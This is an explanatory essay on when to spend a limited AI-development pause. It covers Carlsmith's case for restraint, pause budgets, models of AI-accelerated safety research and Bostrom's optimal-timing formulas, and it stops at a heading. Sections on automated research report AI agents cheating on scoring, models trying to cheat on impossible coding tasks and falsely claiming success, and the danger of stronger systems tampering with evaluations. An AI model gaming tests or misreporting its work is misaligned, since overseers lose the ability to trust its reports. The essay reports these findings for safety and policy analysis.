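# When to pause AI development: how much safety a limited pause buys at different levels of capability

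## What capability restraint is, and why the time it buys is limited

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, stopping or steering the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) for the sake of safety. Its supporters want to give safety research time to catch up with the systems that companies build. That time is probably scarce. If governments and companies can hold AI development back for only one year in total, they have to decide when to use it. They could use it now, at the present frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence). They could wait until shortly before the disempowerment threshold, the level of capability at which AI systems could take control from humanity if they tried, despite the defences then in place. Or they could build past that level and stop there, with far stronger systems available to help with safety research.

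The danger that motivates a pause comes from how developers train AI. They adjust an enormous number of internal settings until a system's outputs score well on examples and feedback, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A system that scores well may still pursue aims its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Engineers can find and correct this fault in a weak system, but in one that plans well and acts by itself across many computers, it could lead to loss of control, where the system works against people's wishes and they can no longer stop or change it. At worst, humanity would die out or permanently lose its power over the future. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is.

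### The basic argument

In the essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith names three "security factors" that decide whether humanity avoids such an outcome. (He works at the AI developer Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name.) Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk each step in development carries. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

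Carlsmith's toy model places AI capability on a single line. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep its frontier within its safety range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates the frontier and the range's limit, and restraint holds the frontier back when it nears that limit. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that shows some of it, and restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have cleared the way. Restraint achieves little without safety progress, and developers with poor risk evaluation will not know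 when to stop. The cave also contains several expeditions, and one party's caution does not protect the others.

In a 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith bases his case on the fact that safety progress takes time. Before each new generation of AI, developers need to work out how to keep it under control and check that the method works. If the next generation arrives before they have finished, the frontier leaves the safety range. Faster research shortens the wait but doesn't eliminate it. Carlsmith puts great hope in automated safety research, which AI systems largely do themselves, because human specialists are scarce and slow. But these systems also need time to run experiments and check results, and somebody first has to establish that they are safe to use. The argument therefore applies at every stage of development, although the amount of research that fits into a month may differ enormously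 between stages.

Carlsmith addresses people who grant that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only with substantial restraint, but who reject restraint anyway. He points out that their plan in those scenarios is to die. None of this will persuade readers who think loss of control is a fantasy, and he does not try to persuade them. The serious reply to his argument is that restraint does harm too. Carlsmith accepts much of this, including that an international regime may concentrate power in whoever enforces it and that democracies that hold back may lose ground to authoritarian states.

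### How the question arose

The public argument about pausing began on 22 March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale technological risks. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories did not pause, and that September Ben West invited a group of writers to debate the idea in *Debate series* (2023). He had thought the letter unlikely to succeed but saw that it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a strategy. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, collected their posts in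 *AI Pause Debate* (2023). The writers disagreed about, among other things, whether a pause should start at once or wait for evidence of danger, which is an early form of today's question about timing. Carlsmith's essay raised the question again in 2026, the year Anthropic and OpenAI also published statements about a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause for a time if other developers verifiably did the same.

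### Kinds of restraint

People often use "pause" to mean different policies. A pause proper is a temporary stop to a stated activity. A slowdown lets the activity continue at a lower rate, for instance under a cap on computing power. A permanent ban has no planned end. Some proposals fall between a pause and a ban. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, with about 134,000 signatories, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Carlsmith thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, and he doubts that it is possible, since real-world enforcement will be too imperfect to last.

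A conditional pause begins or ends on stated evidence rather than on a set date. The best-known version is the responsible scaling policy, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those measures improve. METR regarded these policies as a first step that companies could take themselves, and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risk. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post from the same autumn, makes the stronger claim that calls for a pause lacked a coherent policy, whereas a rule that developers must pass tests before they scale up was concrete enough to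 adopt.

Supporters of a conditional pause also expected that pausing later would give safety researchers more powerful models to study, and that governments would hold a pause for longer once the evidence of danger was plain. A conditional pause meets less resistance at the start because no company has to stop anything it is already doing. But it depends on tests, so it does not begin if evaluators miss a dangerous ability or a system acquires one between rounds of testing. A pause that starts on a fixed date avoids that failure and is easier to explain, but it may use up limited pause time on systems that are not yet dangerous.

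The two kinds also differ in how they treat the end of a pause. Carlsmith prefers a regime that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can meet and a procedure for letting them proceed. He warns against imagining one long stop in which researchers solve the problem, after which the race resumes as before. Under the regime he prefers, a coalition could divide the year in the opening question between levels, spending, for example, two months at one and six at another.

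Any of these policies must specify what it restricts, and the choice makes a large practical difference. The 2023 letter covered only training. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue, and that only a very small group of developers would have to stop anything. It suggests setting the limit by the total computation in a training run, a rough proxy for how powerful the resulting system is.

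A stop to public release still lets the developer train stronger systems and use them in-house, where outsiders have less chance to examine them. It protects the public from misuse and faulty products, but much less from loss of control, because a misaligned system can do harm from inside the company's network. Stopping internal use as well would close that gap and keep the system from helping to build its successor. But automated safety research is a form of internal use, so a government that stopped all internal use would also stop the research that the pause was meant to make time for. For this reason, Carlsmith wants any regime to leave safety researchers access to capable systems and enough computing power to run them.

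Finally, restraint can be individual or collective. A single developer can act without anyone's agreement. It may burn a lead, which means slowing down while it is ahead and using its head start to work on safety before rivals catch up. Or it may drop out of the race and fall behind, perhaps to publish safety research that others can use. Either way, the developers who carry on still pose a danger. Collective restraint covers several actors through regulation, treaties or coercion. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about domestic regulation, since governments already require detailed safety evidence for aircraft and nuclear power stations. He finds international restraint much harder, because no body has the authority over states that a government has over companies.

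### The pause budget

A pause budget is the total time that an actor or coalition can hold back before something ends the restraint. The restraint can end because rivals catch up, political patience runs out, or somebody evades the rules. Background risk adds up during the restraint rather than ending it, and may make the last part of the budget not worth using.

The first limit on a developer acting alone is its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the lead is four months. If the developer stops completely, the rival catches up in four months. If it drops to half speed, the rival needs eight months, during which the developer makes four months' worth of progress. Either way, its safety staff gain four extra months. More generally, if the lead is *L* months and the developer moves at a fraction *s* of the rival's pace, the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months and the developer makes *sL*/(1 −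 *s*) months of progress. The difference, which is the extra time for safety work, is always *L*. As Carlsmith puts it, "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you". This calculation assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader. A rival that relies on the leader's published methods will slow down too, so the lead will last longer. If a rival steals the leader's secrets, the lead is smaller than it appears.

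The value of those months also depends on when the leader uses them. A commenter on the forum post *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* suggested that safety research probably becomes more productive as developers approach artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. If so, regulation that slows only the front-runners could leave them less time for their most useful safety research before the second-placed developer catches up.

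Political patience limits how long companies and governments can pause. Investors and customers may tire of a developer that has paused, and a new head of government may withdraw from an agreement that a predecessor signed. Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint. He also expects that it could change dramatically as AI affects more people and evidence of danger accumulates, though a badly run pause could cause a backlash without improving safety. It is harder to estimate how long political patience will last than to estimate the size of a lead over competitors.

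Evasion matters most for agreements among many parties. Frontier training currently takes huge numbers of specialised chips. A handful of firms supply these chips, and they sit in large, power-hungry data centres that inspectors can find. A secret project with far fewer chips would start well behind, but better algorithms would gradually let it do more with the chips it had. Carlsmith guesses that, for at least a few years, a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody was building potentially world-ending AI, but he does not extend that confidence to decades.

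Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes that safe advanced AI might reduce. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a rate of 0.75 per cent, and Carlsmith adds a rough 0.1 per cent a year for an existential catastrophe from sources other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove both risks. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on the relative weight given to people now alive and the survival of civilisation. Carlsmith thinks a pause could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The inputs are crude, and the background rate could rise during a pause if existing AI tools make biological weapons easier to produce.

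These limits depend on who pauses, which the common remark that "we only have a few months" often obscures. The remark may well be true of a developer whose rivals are a few months behind. A law that binds every company in one country removes the competition among them, so the limit becomes the country's lead over other countries. The Future of Life Institute was referring to that lead in 2023 when it told critics that six months was not long enough for others to catch up. A longer pause by one bloc is less clearly helpful. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* judges the effect on catastrophic risk ambiguous if the West alone stopped large training runs while chip production continued, since development could move to countries with looser rules and the extra hardware would speed up later catch-up.

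The length of a pause that includes every serious competitor depends on how long governments stay committed and how well inspectors detect cheating, rather than on a known lead over rivals. Both commitment and inspection can improve with effort. Such a pause could last several years, or it could collapse in its first weeks and buy less time than a strong developer's lead would.

How much time restraint is likely to buy also determines which plans are worth starting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, would use a halt to raise human intelligence until people could solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects most biological ways of doing this to take more than a decade, even with help from AI. A coalition that can count on only two or three years needs work that produces results sooner. He favors research on actual AI systems, with AI doing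 as much of it as developers can safely allow.

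## How much safety a month of pause buys at different capability levels

A month of pause improves safety only through the work people do during it, so its value depends on the kind of work and on how much the AI systems available at the time can help. Systems close to the disempowerment threshold would be much better assistants than today's, and researchers could examine them directly for dangerous behaviour. Supporters of a late pause therefore expect one late month to be worth several early ones. Experiments from 2026 support that expectation for research with measurable targets, but much less so for research that depends on judgement.

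### What the time is for

Most people who want a pause want it for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A researcher comes up with a training method, tries it, and checks that it works in new situations without making the model worse at other things. Few people can do this work, so Carlsmith thinks a pause that relied on human researchers alone would have to be very long if the alignment problem turns out to be hard. He gives no figure, and any figure would be a guess because nobody knows how much of the problem remains.

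Automated safety research could take far less time, because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, around the clock. Experiments and human checks would then limit how fast the research goes.

Carlsmith estimates that human enhancement, the plan of Yudkowsky and Soares, would take more than a decade because it has several slow steps in a row. Biologists would have to find an enhancement that works and produce people who have it, and those people would then have to do the alignment research. AI could speed up the biology but could do little to speed up the alignment research, since the enhanced researchers would be few and would still think at the speed of a biological brain. Carlsmith adds that smarter humans might seek power for themselves, as people fear AI might.

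Whole brain emulation would avoid the biological speed limit. It means copying the working structure of a human brain into software closely enough to keep the person's abilities and motives. The copies could run fast and in large numbers, as AI systems do. Carlsmith believes the technology is still far off, despite recent signs that a map of a brain's wiring may be enough to recover some of its behaviour. He cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so adding many more could speed up progress considerably. Advanced AI could speed it up further, so emulation would also gain from a late pause. But it depends on slow laboratory experiments, and Carlsmith expects it to take longer than building capable automated safety researchers.

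Governments and companies could also prepare society for advanced AI, or strengthen the pause itself, for example by improving inspections. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an EA Forum discussion about how to improve the long-term future if humanity survives, suggested that researchers use a pause now to work out how to make AI systems competent at philosophy. Researchers could also press companies to consider how a system should act when it is unsure what is right, and make more people aware of these questions before development resumed. Much of this work depends on legislation and public debate, which better AI may not speed up much. For such work, an early month of pause is worth about as much as a late one. Some of it has to happen early, because inspectors need training before a late pause begins.

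### Why later months may be worth more

During the 2023 debate, the blog post *Pause For Thought* described a "Surgical Pause". Under this proposal, any six-month pause should come right before dangerous AI arrives, because alignment researchers do better work with more advanced systems to experiment on.

A weak model may not have the fault that researchers need to study. A system that can't plan for a week can't carry out a week-long deception, so researchers can't use it to test a remedy for one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures have no test. These failures may be new at the frontier, or may have been too minor to measure in weaker models, but they could become dangerous in a stronger successor.

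The other reason to wait is that more capable AI could help with the work done during a pause. In the *Better Futures* thread, a second participant replied to the list of uses for an early pause, saying that a pause would be more beneficial, "plausibly by 10x", once AI could help substantially. They would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, and thought that a pause shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing useful. They called these views very tentative and gave no calculation for the factor of ten.

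To see what a tenfold gain would require, suppose that a share *h* of the research has to stay at human speed and AI does the rest *k* times faster. Work that used to take one month now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* months, so the speed-up is 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*). If *h* is 0.3 and *k* is 10, the speed-up is 1/0.37, or about 2.7. Researchers would then get as much done in six late months as in about 16 early ones.

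The human share of the work, *h*, soon becomes the main limit on the speed-up. If it stays at 0.3, even infinitely fast AI would speed up the work only 3.3 times, so six late months could achieve no more than 20 early ones. A tenfold speed-up would require people to hand over about 91 per cent of the work to AI that does its part 100 times faster. Anything that AI cannot speed up counts towards *h*, including experiments that take weeks to run and the time officials need to decide whether they believe the results.

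The illustration also compares late research with research by humans alone, but researchers already use AI. If AI makes today's researchers 1.5 times faster, the advantage of waiting falls from a factor of 2.7 to 1.8.

### What AI systems have achieved in research so far

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well AI systems do a well-defined piece of safety research. They chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each fault, five research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from three to five public tests. It repeated this process for up to 48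 hours. The agents could read one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model. An automatic check disqualified any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement held on a further test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the repairs were far from complete. When Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy task to see which parts of their set-up mattered, the full set-up closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

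For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts and some attempts score well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison either. The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

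Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human proposal, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So the human share *h* may be quite small for this kind of work. People decide which faults matter and build the tests, and AI can do most of the searching.

The agents depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95 per cent used a family of training methods whose most common version also dates from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the sycophancy score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent of the gap, although they tried this only once. This counts against the claim that a pause just after GPT-4 would have been almost useless, because people who worked on the models of that time found methods that much stronger AI still relies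 on three years later. With more time they might have found others, although they found these without a pause.

A smaller test came closer to the conditions of a late pause, when researchers would use existing AI to make its stronger successor safe. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its safety training. The test scored Opus 4.8's behaviour in simulated situations meant to provoke misconduct. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 brought the score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent.

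It is uncertain whether any of this would work near the disempowerment threshold. The agents repaired faults that people had already identified and could measure quickly. More capable systems may have faults that show up only during days of independent work, so each attempted repair would take days to test. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

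Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of the experiment's 1,601 attempts, but it may not stay that rare. Most of the agents that cheated had just resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and they were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable system that did try could tamper with the scoring, which is one of the dangers of using very strong AI for safety work.

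A second experiment gave AI a much less defined task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data reaching a certain type of model. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for specialised chips. People who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers by the standards of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

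The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed earlier work, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much weaker. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had first considered, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly said the papers were not good enough, the agents added caveats to the text rather than starting again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way, but used up its budget in just over two days.

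Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Still, the papers' faults were plain enough that these biases probably did not decide the verdicts. The larger uncertainty is whether judgement improves along with other abilities. Longer reasoning produced better papers than the trial runs without it, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models. The experiment also left the agents to manage whole projects. In a real pause, a researcher could check on an agent every morning and tell it to abandon a dead end, and the experiment did not measure how much such a team could do.

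Both experiments relied mainly on Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. The agents did well when they had a score to measure their progress, and badly when they had to judge it themselves. A late pause will therefore gain most from AI labour if researchers have already turned their questions into tests, which they can start doing now.

### Research that is hard to check

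Some safety questions may never have a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that such questions are more common in alignment than in capability research. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would turn against people if it had the chance, which they cannot safely test directly. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. Human judgement about this may be systematically wrong, and training an AI system on human approval would pass those errors on to the system.

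Finally, the developer needs an overall estimate of whether the next system is safe. That estimate can be wrong even when every experiment behind it is sound. Ten experiments that share a false assumption provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, and somebody has to notice that they share it. AI researchers make this harder, even if they have no bad intentions, because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. They may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

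Current models misreport their results on hard tasks fairly often. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but catching them will be harder when the work is harder to verify.

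In the earlier illustration, extra checking raises the human share. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the speed-up drops from 2.7 to 1.8, and as much work gets done in six late months as in 11 early ones. Skipping the checks would save time but could be worse than having no AI help, since a convincing but mistaken safety report might lead a government to end the pause.

The participant in the *Better Futures* thread who favoured an early pause also worried about philosophy and long-term strategy. AI training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and these fields offer neither. By the time of a late pause, AI might be excellent at mathematics, coding and persuasion but still poor at working out what people should aim for. It might even set philosophy back, if it produced persuasive bad arguments more easily than good ones. An early pause would give people time to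 correct this imbalance before they depended on AI advice.

The participant who preferred to wait replied that philosophy needs only thinking and, unlike science, does not have to wait for experiments. AI might therefore speed up philosophy less than mathematics or coding but more than laboratory science. This participant thought that AI systems had been fairly good at philosophical reasoning so far, but accepted that they would not speed it up at all if they could not do it properly. Neither side offered measurements. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents were worst at choosing a direction and recognising when it had failed, which gives some support to the worry. But a machine-learning paper is only a rough guide to how AI would do in philosophy.

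If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the case for a late pause is stronger, because that is when ordinary development leaves the least time to prepare. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that AI makes capability research 10 times faster and safety research 2.7 times faster. Without a pause, each new level of capability then arrives with only 27 per cent as much safety work behind it as it would have had without AI's help. But a late pause has to be thorough, because if a tenth of the capability research continued, in secret or as a by-product of safety work, capability would still advance as fast as it did before AI began to help.

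### How to divide a limited pause budget

An actor that can pause for only a fixed number of months should use each one at the stage where it would reduce risk the most. That isn't always the most dangerous stage, because another month of research there might barely reduce the risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the early stage of development carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that *t* months of pause at that stage reduce it to 2 × exp(−*t*/12) per cent. The late stage carries a 20 per cent risk, which *t* months of pause reduce to 20 × exp(−*t*/6) per cent. The late risk falls at twice the proportional rate because researchers have better AI to study and work with. An early pause initially removes about 0.17 percentage points of risk a month (2/12), while a late pause initially removes about 3.3 (20/6).

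The late rate falls as researchers finish the easier work. After 12 months it is still 0.45 points a month, well above the 0.17 points from the first month of an early pause, so all of a 12-month budget should go to a late pause. The late rate falls to 0.17 only after 18 months, so an early pause is worthwhile only if the budget is longer than that. With 24 months, the best split is about 20 months late and 4 early.

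| Total budget | Months early | Months late | Early risk left (%) | Late risk left (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 0 | 0.7 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| 12 months | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| 12 months | 0 | 12 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 24 months | 12 | 12 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 24 months | 4 | 20 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 0 | 24 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

With a long budget, the exact split matters little. Saving all 24 months for the late stage leaves only about 0.2 points more risk than the best split. Using a short budget entirely on the early stage adds far more risk.

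Choosing month by month works only if each extra month at a stage achieves less than the one before. Carlsmith seems to expect this, because he thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for alignment research. But suppose safety requires solutions to four separate problems, and the chance of solving each within *t* months is 1 − exp(−*t*/24). The chance of solving all four is 2.4 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and 36 per cent after three. The second year adds far more to the chance of success than the first, so a planner who looked only one month ahead might never start a pause. Human enhancement is an extreme case, because it may contribute nothing for a decade and a great deal afterwards. For projects like these, planners have to compare whole blocks of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of delay accounts for uneven progress by dividing it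 into phases.

The example also assumes that early research does nothing for the late risk, which is too pessimistic given how much Chen's agents relied on methods from 2023. If an early month instead reduces the late risk 37% as much as a late month does, as a speed-up of 2.7 implies, all 12 months of pause should still come late. That changes only if AI makes late research less than about 1.6 times as fast as early research.

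Early research matters more when the late pause might never happen. In *ai pause the case for asap*, Katja Grace doubts the common assumption that there is a fixed stock of "pausing credit" to save up. Even if there is, a government may lose its chance to use it. In the original example, 12 late months remove 17.3 percentage points of risk and 12 early months remove 1.3, so waiting removes more risk on average even if the late pause has only an 8 per cent chance of happening. If early research carries over at the 0.37 rate, the 12 early months remove 11.7 points, and waiting is better only if that chance is above 68 per cent. If half as much carries over, the threshold is 43 per cent.

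## How long to wait: models of the best delay

A planner with a fixed pause budget only has to decide when to use it, but one who could pause for as long as they liked would also have to decide when to stop. That decision depends on how much harm the delay does. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing, so people who die during a pause could lose many years of life. Several models compare that loss with how much waiting reduces the risk. The most detailed is by Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to establish the study of catastrophic risks from AI.

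### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can put off a bypass operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon, but may die of the disease first. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because refusing to play that game is safe, whereas without superintelligence about 170,000 people still die each day.

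In the paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He leaves future generations for later work, along with more exotic matters such as the moral status of digital minds.

In his simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, so people live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

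The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

Catastrophe in this model means human extinction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people who care only about their own lifespan could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. But by that measure, a takeover that left people healthy but powerless would be almost no loss, although it is one of the outcomes that supporters of a pause most want to prevent. The calculation also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, an equivalence that hardly any government would accept.

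### Finding the best launch date

If safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, the choice is about when to launch. Bostrom's timing model uses these quantities:

- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes. The equivalent continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so the risk after *t* years is *p*₀ exp(−*rt*).
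- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 per cent.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 per cent.

A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time *t*, are

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)]/*m*₁

The first part is the time the person expects to live before the launch. The rest is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. *E*(*t*) is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

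*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) exp(−*rt*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁

Solving for *t* gives the best launch time:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

The condition can be written in terms of *p*, the risk that remains at launch, as *rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁. The left side is the yearly rate at which waiting removes risk. The right side is the yearly loss from waiting. It equals the chance that a person dies that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount because a year of waiting is still a year of life. People should wait while the left side is larger.

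For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

At 2 per cent progress, the first year of waiting would remove about 1 percentage point of risk but do harm equivalent to 1.2 points, so waiting isn't worthwhile. At 90 per cent, the first year removes 45 points, and within two years the remaining risk is too small to justify the deaths from waiting longer. The best delay is longest, at 9.6 years, when progress is about 7.5 per cent, because each year removes enough risk to justify waiting but the work takes a long time.

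The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not the risk they should accept at the end. At 5 per cent progress, it's best to launch once the risk has fallen to 32 per cent, whether it began at 50 or 90. (One printed result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appears to be a mistake. It gives a delay of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent starting risk and 1 per cent progress, where the formula gives 31.4.)

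### How many people die during a delay

An annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for a short pause. It assumes that everyone faces the same chance of death every year, which has to be 2.5 per cent for people to live another 40 years on average. But most people are young enough to be unlikely to die soon, and their risk rises as they age. Only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year.

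The condition for launching still holds when the death rate changes over time, provided *m*₀ is the rate at the launch date among people alive today. For a pause of a few years, 0.75 per cent is much closer to the true death rate. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and progress is 50 per cent a year, using this figure raises the best delay from 3.9 years to 5.7. If progress is 5 per cent a year, the best delay rises from 8.8 years to about 29, but this is an overestimate because people alive today would be dying at a higher rate by then.

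The death rate also determines how much a year of delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Once the remaining risk is small, a further year must reduce it by about 2.4 percentage points at Bostrom's rate, but only about 0.7 at the lower rate.

This difference can decide whether to pause. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and a year of research would remove a tenth of it, or 1 percentage point. A year's pause would be worthwhile at a death rate of 0.75 per cent, where it has to remove only about 0.6 points, but not at Bostrom's rate, where it has to remove about 2.2. His death rate is hard to defend for short pauses, so his shorter delays are probably too short even for someone who accepts the rest of the model.

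### Impatience, better lives and caution

The basic model gives a year of life in the distant future the same value as a year now. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth only about 33 present years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people already expect. Success is then worth 1.8 times as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times, so people have less reason to gamble on it. The discount rate, *ρ*, enters the formula beside *m*₀ and *r*:

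*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

For a 50 per cent starting risk and 5 per cent progress, the best delay rises from 8.8 to 15.3 years. At 2 per cent progress, where an immediate launch was best in the basic model, it becomes 21.6 years. At 50 per cent progress it stays at 3.9 years, because the risk falls so fast that the discount hardly matters.

Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the best delay falls from 15.3 years to 5.7. Discounting can then shorten the delay instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Even if the improvement were unlimited, with 50 per cent progress a year and a 3 per cent discount rate, people should still wait until the risk falls to about 7 per cent, because they can enjoy the better life only if they survive the launch.

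The models so far also value a coin toss between instant death and twice as many remaining years the same as keeping the years one has, though few people would accept that bet. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a standard formula from economics in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. A life of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years is worth *x*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the degree of caution. His main choice for *γ* is 0.26. With a 50 per cent starting risk, 10 per cent progress, a 3 per cent discount and life twice as good, this caution lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

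The launch would still carry a 21 per cent risk of killing everyone. Bostrom takes *γ* from research on how people value the length of their own lives. That research is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept on behalf of everyone they know, or in exchange for centuries of extra life.

### A short pause once AGI exists

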